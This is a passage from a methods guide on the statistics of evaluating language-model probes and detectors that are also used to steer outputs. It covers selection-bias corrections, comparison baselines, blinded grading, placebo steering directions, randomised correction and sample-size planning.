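Sometimes a team has only a summary, such as one gain and one standard error for each setting, and so cannot split the questions. Data thinning creates two independent copies of such an estimate by adding random noise. For an estimate Y with a normal error of known standard deviation σ, the analyst chooses a share ε between 0 and 1, draws a random number ζ with variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

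selection copy = εY + ζ

inference copy = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The two copies add up to Y. A high ζ raises one and lowers the other, which exactly cancels the correlation they would otherwise have.

With ε = 0.5 and σ = 2, ζ has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the draw is 0.5 for the setting with a gain of 6 and 0.2 for the setting with a gain of 5. The selection copies are then 3.5 and 2.7, so the team chooses the first setting. Its inference copy is 2.5, which the team doubles to get an estimated gain of 5.0, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 10.5. The interval is as wide as the one from splitting the questions in half.

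When layers are correlated, the copies of different layers are independent only if the added noise has the same correlations as the original errors, so the team must know or estimate those correlations. Thinning also can't divide a single right-or-wrong grade into two independent parts. Data fission can divide the grade because it allows the two parts to be dependent and adjusts for the dependence, but Neufeld and colleagues warn that the adjustment can be very difficult.

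Two other methods recover information that splitting and thinning discard. Data carving uses some of the questions to choose a setting, then all of them to compute the interval, conditional on the choice. Randomised conditional inference uses slightly noisy scores to choose the setting, then the original scores to compute the interval. A small amount of noise avoids most of the extreme intervals that near-ties produce. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, the randomised method gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning for choices of equal quality. Both methods usually require a new derivation for each selection rule, which makes them impractical for a typical search over layers, positions and penalties.

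### Simultaneous intervals and the zoom correction

Another approach is to make the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to be correct at once, so the winner's interval is likely to be correct whichever candidate wins. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the allowed error rate by the number of candidates. For the two steering settings, it gives an interval of 1.5 to 10.5, which is much more useful than −9.0 to 9.6.

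Bonferroni intervals give a weaker guarantee. They cover the true value at the stated rate or better on average over all possible outcomes, but not necessarily when the wrong candidate wins. In a simulation with one truly superior candidate, Neufeld and colleagues found that 90% Bonferroni intervals covered the winner's true value 98% of the time overall but only 81% of the time when an inferior candidate had won. They prefer conditional guarantees for this reason, but accept that the weaker guarantee may be more realistic when conditional intervals are too wide.

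Simultaneous intervals suit correlated layers because the Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence. For 32 layers whose AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.02, it widens the 95% interval from ±0.039 to ±0.063. If the layers' errors all have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, a correction that accounts for this widens the interval only to ±0.055. The team can estimate the correlations by resampling whole questions and recomputing every layer's AUROC each time. The interval is still centred on the top-scoring layer's inflated score, so that score needs a separate correction.

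Candidates with no realistic chance of winning shouldn't widen the interval. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the zoom correction, which concentrates the error allowance on the serious competitors. As the winner's lead grows, the interval shrinks towards the ordinary one. The same interval covers both the winner's value and the value of the truly best candidate.

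The zoom correction may help little with probes. In its simplest form, which makes no assumption about correlations, the lower limit improves only if some candidates trail the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin (0.25 in this example). If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.79, nine layers are close to it, and the other 22 are near chance, the margin falls from 0.063 to about 0.056. If all the layers are above 0.54, the margin does not fall. The method was more useful on data from Chatbot Arena, where it reduced the set of models that might have the highest true win rate from nine to six.

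Hybrid intervals start from a wide simultaneous interval and apply the conditional correction inside it, so a near-tie cannot produce an arbitrarily wide interval. If the simultaneous interval uses a tenth of the error allowance, the lower limit for the two steering settings can't fall below about 0. Zrnic and Fithian consider this method typically the most powerful when the errors are normal with known correlations. *Valuing Winners* found it stable but too conservative.

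### Shrinkage and the leaderboard correction

Some methods correct the winning score itself. Shrinkage moves every estimate towards the average of the group:

corrected score = average + h² × (score − average)

As in the theory of the winner's curse, h² is the share of the variance in candidates' scores that comes from real differences between them. Suppose 32 layers have an average AUROC of 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the best scores 0.80. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, h² is (0.0009 − 0.0004)/0.0009 ≈ 0.56, and the corrected score is 0.74 + 0.56 × (0.80 − 0.74) ≈ 0.77.

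This would be far too strict for correlated layers. At a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the error variance differs between layers, so h² is 0.91 and the corrected score is 0.795. Shrinkage also assumes that the true values scatter around the average in a known pattern, which doesn't fit layers well because early ones are often systematically worse than middle ones. When its assumptions hold, shrinkage is usually more precise than splitting because it uses all the data.

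Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, developed a correction for leaderboards of language models that doesn't require a pattern for the true values. They draw a random sample of tasks, with repetition, and rank the models on it. They then record how much higher the winner scores on this sample than on the full benchmark, average over thousands of samples, and subtract the result from the leader's published score:

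correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the sample − same model's score on the full benchmark)

N is the number of tasks in the benchmark and m is the number in each sample, with m = 268 for N = 500. If the samples were as large as the benchmark, the small gaps between leading models, which may be due to chance, would influence the rankings too much. Smaller samples increase the effect of chance relative to those gaps. The factor √(m/N) then scales the result back to the full benchmark.

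The method keeps the results of all models on a task together, so it allows for any correlation between them. Xu and colleagues tested it on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on one half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, it reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single score fell less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes bias but not noise.

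In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two systems shared the lead with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. This small adjustment matters for claims of progress. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were too small to exceed the inflation that Xu and colleagues estimate. The largest adjustment, 3.9 points, was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

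To apply the same procedure to layers, a team would first have to train the probes on other questions. It could then resample whole questions and choose the best layer each time. The proof covers scores that are averages over tasks, such as accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of answers, so the correction would need separate validation for that metric. Xu and colleagues also warn that the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise. It doesn't cover candidates that developers improved by repeatedly checking the same benchmark, as in the self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied.

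### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, addresses the problem of repeated checking. The team never sees the held-out results directly. For each new setting, a program compares the score on the tuning questions with the score on the held-out ones. If they are close, it returns the tuning score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

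For example, suppose the threshold is 0.03. If a probe scores 0.81 in tuning and 0.80 on held-out questions, the team sees 0.81. If it scores 0.90 in tuning and 0.79 on held-out questions, the team sees a score near 0.79 and learns that it has overfitted. Each such warning uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the team needs new questions.

The method requires independent questions and a program that enforces the rules. It works for any number of correlated layers and, unlike most of the other corrections, allows later settings to depend on earlier results. The threshold and the noise limit its precision, so it suits large question sets better than the few hundred labelled answers that many probe studies use.

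### Prediction-powered inference

A team may have thousands of answers but trusted grades for only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions for all the answers and corrects them with the graded ones. For an average such as accuracy, the estimate is

average prediction on ungraded answers + average of (grade − prediction) on graded answers

Suppose a probe selects which answers are returned, and its scores average 0.85 over thousands of them. The team grades a random sample of 400 answers selected the same way, on which the scores average 0.86 and 76% of the answers are correct. The estimated accuracy is 0.85 + (0.76 − 0.86) = 0.75. The correction works despite the selection because the graded sample measures how much the scores overstate accuracy on selected answers. Grades for unselected answers would measure a different error.

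The estimate is valid even if the probe is inaccurate, but a better probe makes the estimate more precise. With many ungraded answers and the best weighting of the predictions, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between score and grade. Selection lowers this correlation. In the normal model, it drops from 0.71 among all answers to 0.48 among best-of-16 winners, so the largest possible reduction in variance drops from 50% to 23%.

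The graded answers must be a random sample of the answers the team wants to assess, so the team can't grade only the ones the detector flagged. The predictions must also come from a model that was not trained on the graded answers. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an analyst breaks this second condition.

The experiment used data on 46,418 locations to estimate how house prices relate to income, night-time lighting and road length. In one setup, the model that predicted prices was trained on 1,000 separate locations. In the other, it was also trained on the 1,000 labelled locations used for the correction. The table shows how often 90% intervals contained the true coefficient in 200 simulations. The intervals come from a version of the method that weights the predictions by their usefulness.

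| Coefficient | Separate training data | Labelled data reused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 88.0% | 47.0% |
| Income | 89.0% | 51.0% |
| Night-time lighting | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Road length | 95.0% | 88.0% |

Reusing training data to compute the correction made the method look much more powerful than it was. The interval for the intercept was 66% narrower than one from the labelled data alone, but the real improvement was about 6%. A model's errors are unusually small on its own training data, so the correction is too small and its uncertainty is underestimated. The problem disappeared when the model was also trained on 23,000 separate locations, because the reused locations then had little influence on it.

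Probes could be especially vulnerable to overfitting. A linear probe with 2,048 weights can usually fit 1,000 labelled answers perfectly if nothing penalises large weights. The differences between grades and predictions on those answers would then be close to zero, so the correction would have almost no effect. Cross-fitting solves this by scoring each graded answer with a probe trained on other questions, but it doesn't guarantee a narrower interval. Song and colleagues found that cross-fitted intervals were sometimes wider than those from the labelled data alone when the predictions were weak.

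Prediction-powered inference does not correct for choosing among layers. If the team uses the graded answers to pick the layer with the best result, it needs another data split or one of the other corrections.

### Which biases each method removes

All these methods address errors caused by using the same data for two purposes. They don't fix a shared grader, a wrong baseline or a misspecified score. A detector that passes a careful test on ordinary outputs can also still fail on steered ones.

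In the table, "fitting" means bias from testing a probe on answers it was trained on, "inflated score" means how much the chosen setting's score is overstated on average, and "narrow interval" means an interval calculated without accounting for the choice of setting.

| Method | Fitting | Inflated score | Narrow interval | Suits many correlated layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split by question | Removed | Removed | Removed | Yes |
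| Nested cross-validation | Removed | Removed | Needs allowance for shared data | Yes |
| Cross-fitting | Removed | Removed if all tuning stays inside the folds | Needs allowance for shared data | Yes |
| Repeated splits | Removed | Removed | Removed with special calibration | Yes, but slow |
| Conditional interval | Remains | Removed | Removed | Only with known correlations |
| Data thinning | Remains | Removed | Removed | Only with known correlations |
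| Simultaneous intervals, zoom correction | Remains | Remains | Removed | Yes |
| Shrinkage | Remains | Removed if its model is right | Removed if its model is right | Only with known correlations |
| Leaderboard correction | Remains | Mostly removed | Remains | Yes, for accuracy |
| Reusable holdout | Removed | Removed up to a tolerance | Removed up to a tolerance | Yes, with many questions |
| Prediction-powered inference | Removed with a separate or cross-fitted probe | Remains | Remains | Needs another method for the choice |

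## How to evaluate a detector that is also used to steer

No statistical correction can supply a missing baseline or an independent grader, so the team has to arrange both before it collects any results.

The protocol below is for the team whose model samples four answers to each question and returns the one its probe scores highest. It also covers systems that edit activations or correct flagged answers. None of the studies described so far followed all of it. In the table, "published" marks a step that researchers have used with language models or similar systems, "medicine" a step borrowed from clinical research, and "new" a suggestion without a published test. An "arm" is one of the versions being compared, as in a clinical trial.

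| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Divide the questions into four sets and keep related questions together | Published, but the separate set for the threshold is new |
| 2. Measure detection value while the detector runs without acting | Medicine |
| 3. Compare the detector with five other ways of answering | Published separately, new as a full set |
| 4. Hide the arm from an independent grader | Medicine |
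| 5. For activation editing, add placebo directions and count refusals | Published |
| 6. For triggered correction, randomise which flagged answers the system corrects | Medicine, but randomly placed repairs are new |
| 7. Measure the detector again on steered outputs | Published |
| 8. Fix the number of questions in advance and analyse results by question | Published |

### Four sets of questions

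The team uses the first set to fit the probe, the second to choose settings such as the layer and steering strength, the third to set the threshold, and the fourth to take a single final measurement.

The third set matters when a score triggers a correction or an abstention. The chosen settings did well on the second set partly by luck, so a threshold based on the same scores would tend to cause more false alarms than planned. Even with a separate set of 300 correct answers, a threshold meant to flag 5% of correct answers could flag anywhere from about 2.5% to 7.5%. A team that only returns the highest-scoring answer needs no threshold and can merge the second and third sets.

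All answers to a question belong in the same set, along with answers to its paraphrases and translations and to other questions about the same document. Grouping related questions also affects the margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that treated questions as independent with standard errors that allowed for groups. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard errors that allowed for groups were three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, they were only 10% larger, so a team has to calculate the effect for its own questions.

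### Detection value with the detector running but not acting

Hospitals test prediction models in silent trials. The model runs on new patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its predictions, so the predictions can't affect treatment. *The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

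The team can do the same with its probe by logging scores in the finished system without acting on them. This could reveal, for example, that the deployed model uses a different prompt template from the one used to produce the probe's training data. For each question in the fourth set, the system samples four answers and logs their scores, and the grader marks all four. The team then computes the pooled and within-question AUROC and the calibration error on these answers, which the detector has not influenced.

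For best-of-N selection, the same data can also be used to measure the detector's value for steering, because choosing an answer doesn't change its text. Once all four answers are graded, evaluators can score any rule for choosing among them without more labels. Activation editing and triggered correction produce new text, which must also be graded.

Computing AUROC separately for short and long answers is an easy way to check whether the probe merely detects length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length groups, so length could not explain its accuracy. AUROC was 0.865 for the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31 examples.

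### Comparison arms for best-of-N

| Arm | Answer returned | What comparing it with the detector measures |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | A single ordinary answer | The gain over sampling once |
| Random pick | Any of the same four answers | The gain from the scores alone |
| Majority vote | The most common of the four | The gain over simple agreement |
| Surface features | The best of the four by length and format | The gain over visible cues |
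| Detector | The highest probe score | |
| Perfect selection | A correct answer, if there is one | The gain still available |

The first two arms should be equally accurate on average. If they aren't, another part of the system, such as a filter that discards unfinished answers, may have improved the candidates, and the team should not attribute that improvement to the detector. Instead of drawing the random pick, the team can use its expected accuracy on each question, which is the share of the four answers that are correct. This removes some noise. If users would otherwise receive a greedy answer, greedy decoding should be an additional arm.

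The surface-feature selector needs to be trained on the same questions as the probe. It is a strong baseline, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often matched or beat more elaborate methods of detecting false answers. A second experiment by Kirin shows how filtering can change the comparison. The surface selector had been slightly ahead when some candidates lacked a readable conclusion. When every candidate had one, the probe picked a correct answer for 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector for 24, compared with an expected 20.7 for random picks. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the probe's lead over the surface selector ran from −6 to 25 percentage points.

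Majority vote is often the hardest baseline to beat. In *TrajSelector* (2025), which introduces a selector that reads hidden states, picking randomly from 64 samples per question gave 44.7% accuracy, majority vote 61.3% and perfect selection 74.9%. Voting therefore achieved 55% of the possible gain over random picking without any detector. When Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question, their probe beat voting on TriviaQA (77.8% to 77.1%) but lost on NQ-open (45.8% to 49.2%).

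A detector is more useful on questions where most samples are wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a learned selector on questions with both correct and incorrect samples. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the selector had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for voting. On school mathematics problems where most samples were correct, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the selector 92.7%. Reporting results separately for these two kinds of question shows whether a system should use voting, the detector or both.

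### Grading without knowledge of the arm

A program or an answer key is the best grader where one exists. Otherwise, the team needs a grader that neither labelled the probe's training answers nor chose any outputs, and the team should hide from the grader which arm of the experiment produced each answer.

Clinical research gives some idea of how much it matters to hide the arm from assessors. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reviews comparisons between trials whose assessors knew which treatment patients received and trials whose assessors did not. For yes-or-no outcomes that required judgment, the odds ratios were 36% more favourable to the treatment when assessors knew, though the 95% interval was wide (4% to 57%). When the reviewers combined subjective and objective outcomes, they found almost no difference. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial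 results*, concludes with moderate certainty that assessors who know the treatment probably overstate its benefit. Hiding the arm therefore matters more when a person rates a long answer than when a program compares two numbers.

When a language model is the grader, the team hides which arm each answer came from by shuffling the answers and removing traces of steering, such as the word "Correction". If the repairs are still recognisable, the team can extract the claims and have each one graded on its own.

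The grader should also be tested against human raters. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) required its automatic judge to reach an F1 score of 0.80 against human ratings. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false labels.) The judge scored 0.56, so the paper's main conclusions about written answers rest only on the human ratings. Bajwa and Poesio list the lack of a comparison between their judge and human raters as a limitation. The test should cover every arm, because a grader that overrates all arms equally affects the gain much less than one that overrates only steered answers.

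### Placebo directions for activation editing

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its answers. Steering with a placebo direction shows how much of the change would have happened without using the detector's direction.

Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to stop a 14-billion-parameter model from agreeing with users' false beliefs. They compared it with 320 random directions, which had 26.5% of its effect on average, and none matched its effect.

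Placebos should be equally strong, but two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled the directions so that each changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). They did not use the test questions to set the scale.

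Shuffled-label directions are a stricter placebo than random directions. The developer computes them from the same training activations with the same method, but randomises which answers are labelled correct. Unlike random directions, they preserve patterns in the activations that have nothing to do with correctness.

A shuffled direction can still resemble the real one. Luo and colleagues measured the resemblance by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A quarter of their shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had cosines above 0.80. A shuffled direction that works may therefore be a near copy of the real one, so the team should report the cosines, which it can compute without running the model.

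Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a different reason for a shuffled direction to work. Their small Llama model answered "entailment" to every logic question, so it scored 0% on questions whose answer was "contradiction". Steering raised that score to 100%. A shuffled-label direction did the same, while random vectors of equal size had no effect. The direction only pushed the model from one label to the other. Steering also reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions that the model had previously answered well.

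Yuan and Vlachos therefore recommend testing on questions the model already answers well, and comparing the edit with a direct increase in the probability of one label. Luo and colleagues used a similar check, writing each question in two versions, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right. Across two models and two measures, steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right, as if the model had become more inclined to disagree with users whether or not they were right.

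The number of placebos limits the strength of the conclusion. If k of B placebos do at least as well as the real direction, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 placebos. Generating and grading written answers for all 19 takes a lot of work. The team could run all of them on multiple-choice questions and only a few on written answers, but that would give a p-value only for the multiple-choice effect.

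Steering can also improve a score without improving the answers, by making the model refuse more or answer more briefly. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), a steering direction lowered a measure of stereotyping by making the model choose "unknown". On religion questions where the context settled the answer, it moved 83% of responses to "unknown", and accuracy fell from 48% to 8%. In another category, instructing the model to abstain, without steering, lowered the stereotype rate from 52% to 32%. Prompting the model to be cautious is therefore a useful extra comparison.

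Truthfulness scores have the same weakness. *IDEEA* uses a judge that counts "I have no comment" as true. It reports that inference-time intervention raised the truth rate of Llama 2 7B, but 31% of the model's answers were refusals. The team should report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, along with average length.

### Randomised correction

When a live system corrects every flagged answer, nobody can observe what would have happened without the correction. Leaving a random share of flagged answers uncorrected solves this.

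In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, the detector flagged 160, of which 120 were false, and the correction step repaired 90. Suppose a coin toss had decided which flagged claims to correct:

| Flagged claims | Number | Still false |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| Corrected | 80 | 15 (19%) |

The first row gives the detector's precision, 0.75. The difference between the rows gives the value of correction, which removes errors from 56% of flagged claims.

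The same data can recover the detector's recall. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive formulas for hospital alerts that prompt treatment. Let e be the change in the overall error rate caused by correction and a the share of claims that the detector flags. Then

original precision = observed precision − e/a

original recall = 1 − (unflagged errors as a share of all claims)/(observed error rate − e)

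If the system corrects every flagged claim, the error rate falls from 20% to 11%, so the change in error rate, e, is −0.09. The share of claims flagged, a, is 0.16. The observed precision of 0.19 becomes 0.19 + 0.09/0.16 = 0.75. Unflagged errors make up 8% of all claims, so recall is 1 − 0.08/0.20 = 0.60. This recall and the corrected precision match the detector's performance on the original text. Ansari and colleagues estimate e from patient records, which requires data on every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. The coin toss gives an estimate of e without those data, −0.56 × 0.16 = −0.09.

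The formulas assume that correction affects only flagged claims, but in *Features as Rewards*, most of the reduction in false claims came from text written after a repair. For long answers, the team should therefore randomise whole answers instead of individual claims. It should also add an arm with the same number of repairs at randomly chosen claims, to measure how much of the benefit depends on using the detector to select claims.

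Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding a model's output can put patients at risk once clinicians rely on it. A test on stored questions avoids this problem because no user sees the answers. A team can generate each answer with and without correction and compare the two. In live use, the team could withhold only a small share of corrections and none on dangerous topics, but it would then have no results for those topics.

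### The detector on steered outputs

The detector's AUROC on steered outputs needs a separate label in the results, because it can fall when steering works and rise when steering does harm.

Activation editing can greatly improve a probe's scores without benefiting users. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) edited the activations of speech recognition models to reduce errors for groups that the models transcribed poorly. In one test, they trained a probe to tell male and female speakers apart, then used a direction from it to shift the activations for male speakers' recordings towards the female side. One layer after the edit, a probe classified 99.87% of these recordings as female, up from 8.09%. By the last layer, the shift had almost disappeared, and the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

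The steered measurement is still necessary if the system uses the score again, for example to withhold returned answers that score low. The team should then choose the threshold using returned answers from the third set, because selection changes the scores and their calibration.

### How many questions

For each question, let D be +1 if the detector's answer is correct and the alternative's is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the gain Δ. If q is the share of questions on which correctness changes, the variance of D is q − Δ². Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general formula for the number of questions, which here becomes

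n ≈ 7.84(q − Δ²)/Δ²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size Δ.

| Share of questions that change (q) | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 310 | 860 | 1,950 |
| 0.15 | 460 | 1,300 | 2,930 |
| 0.30 | 930 | 2,610 | 5,870 |

With 460 questions and q = 0.15, a true gain of five percentage points means that steering with the detector corrects about 46 wrong answers and makes about 23 correct answers wrong.

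The value of q has to come from a pilot or from similar work. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared language models' decisions on pairs of inputs and found that the decision changed in 5% to 20% of pairs. The team can also update q halfway through. Clinical trials do this by counting the changed results without looking at which arm they favour, as described in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026).

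Because q depends on the comparison, a larger gain can be less certain than a smaller one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats a 3.0-point gain from adding evidence to the prompt as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from selecting video frames. Both gains were measured on the same number of questions, but adding evidence changed fewer answers.

Comparing the arms on different questions would be wasteful. On a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that treating the two models' results as independent typically required 2.15 times as many questions as treating them as paired. Users of some common calculators can make the opposite mistake and use too few questions. Adjusting the calculators' output for pairing in the obvious way gives 515 questions in a case that needs 1,028.

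To compute a confidence interval, the team draws whole groups of related questions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the gain each time. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) does this 4,000 times with 304 groups and takes the middle 95% of the results. Correlation within groups also increases the sample size needed. If each question has three paraphrases whose values of D have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average doubles, so the team needs about 920 paraphrases of 310 questions instead of 460 independent questions.

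The team should choose one main comparison in advance, normally with whatever users would otherwise receive. Making three main comparisons with a Bonferroni correction would require about a third more questions. To claim that the detector is no better or worse than voting, the team must rule out a difference larger than a stated margin, because a non-significant difference is not enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that here too, the required number of questions depends on how often the two systems disagree. With q = 0.15, ruling out a difference of more than three points in either direction takes about 1,400 questions.

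One easy check is to run the whole analysis on two arms known to be the same, such as two separate random picks. If the analysis regularly finds a difference between them, it is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs this check with two samples from one model.

### Objections

A team that wants only the steering value can skip most of the grading. Grading four answers to each question takes 1,840 grades to detect a five-point gain and 5,200 to detect a three-point gain. But two answers with the same meaning are either both correct or both wrong, so the team can skip questions on which both arms return the same answer. If the detector and majority vote agree on 70% of the 460 questions needed to detect a five-point gain, only 276 answers to 138 questions need grades. The team can't compute detection value or overall accuracy from these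 grades.

Perhaps no grader is fully independent. When Tan and colleagues selected Icelandic translations, all their neural graders missed the same foreign words. Human checks can limit the damage if the team concentrates them on the answers that affect the result. In the example with 46 corrected answers and 23 made wrong, people would need to re-grade both answers to each of the 69 questions. If they found that 12 of the 46 apparent corrections were still wrong, the gain would fall from 5.0 points to 2.4. They should also check a random sample of the other questions where the two arms gave different answers, since the grader may have missed changes there.

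The third objection is that teams keep developing a system after testing it. If a team changes the system after seeing its final result, the fourth set has become a tuning set. To avoid this, the team can collect enough questions for several final measurements at the start and reserve most of them for later, or use a reusable holdout. If it plans to look at the results several times during one test, it can divide the allowed error rate among the looks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* does this with a very strict threshold early and a nearly normal one at the end. Allowing unlimited looks roughly doubled the threshold for a significant result in Kotawala's analysis.

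Keeping a record of every attempt also helps. Bourrel and colleagues published all 22 of their follow-up tests. Steering reduced errors in 18 of them, but only nine had a 95% interval that excluded zero. They had picked these tests after a wider search, and warn that the proportions are not an unbiased estimate of how often steering works.

### A cheaper version

A small team can start with a task where a program checks the answers. The team fits the probe on about 500 questions and chooses the layer by cross-validation on the same questions, so it needs neither a second nor a third set. It then samples four answers to each of 460 new questions, logs the scores, and compares the probe with a random pick, majority vote and the surface-feature selector. All four methods use the same answers, so the extra comparisons add almost no computation. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the paired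 and grouped calculations.

With 150 questions and q = 0.15, the team could reliably detect only gains of about nine points or more. A test of this size may be enough to reject a method that promises large improvements, but not to choose between two good methods.

For activation editing, five random directions are too few for a significance test, but they show roughly how much editing along an arbitrary direction changes the results. The team should also count refusals and test the edit on questions the model already answers correctly. For triggered correction, the team can grade 100 to 200 flagged answers, each with and without the correction.

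### Reporting checklist

1. The number of questions and groups in each set, and the purpose of each set.
2. Every setting the team tried, including those that failed.
3. Pooled and within-question AUROC, with calibration error, on randomly sampled answers while the detector was not acting.
4. The accuracy of every arm, with the number of samples and the sampling temperature.
5. The main comparison and the date the team chose it.
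6. The gain, the number of answers corrected and made wrong, a 95% interval resampled by group, and the smallest gain the test could reliably detect.
7. The source of the training labels and of the final grades, whether the grader could tell the arms apart, and its agreement with people in each arm.
8. The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and the average length.
9. For activation editing: how the team matched the strength of the placebos, the effects of random and shuffled-label directions, their cosines with the real direction, and accuracy on questions the model already answered correctly.
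10. For triggered correction: the share of flagged answers left uncorrected, whether the team randomised claims or whole answers, and the effect of randomly placed repairs.
11. AUROC and calibration on steered outputs, under a separate name.
12. The number of times the team has used the final set.
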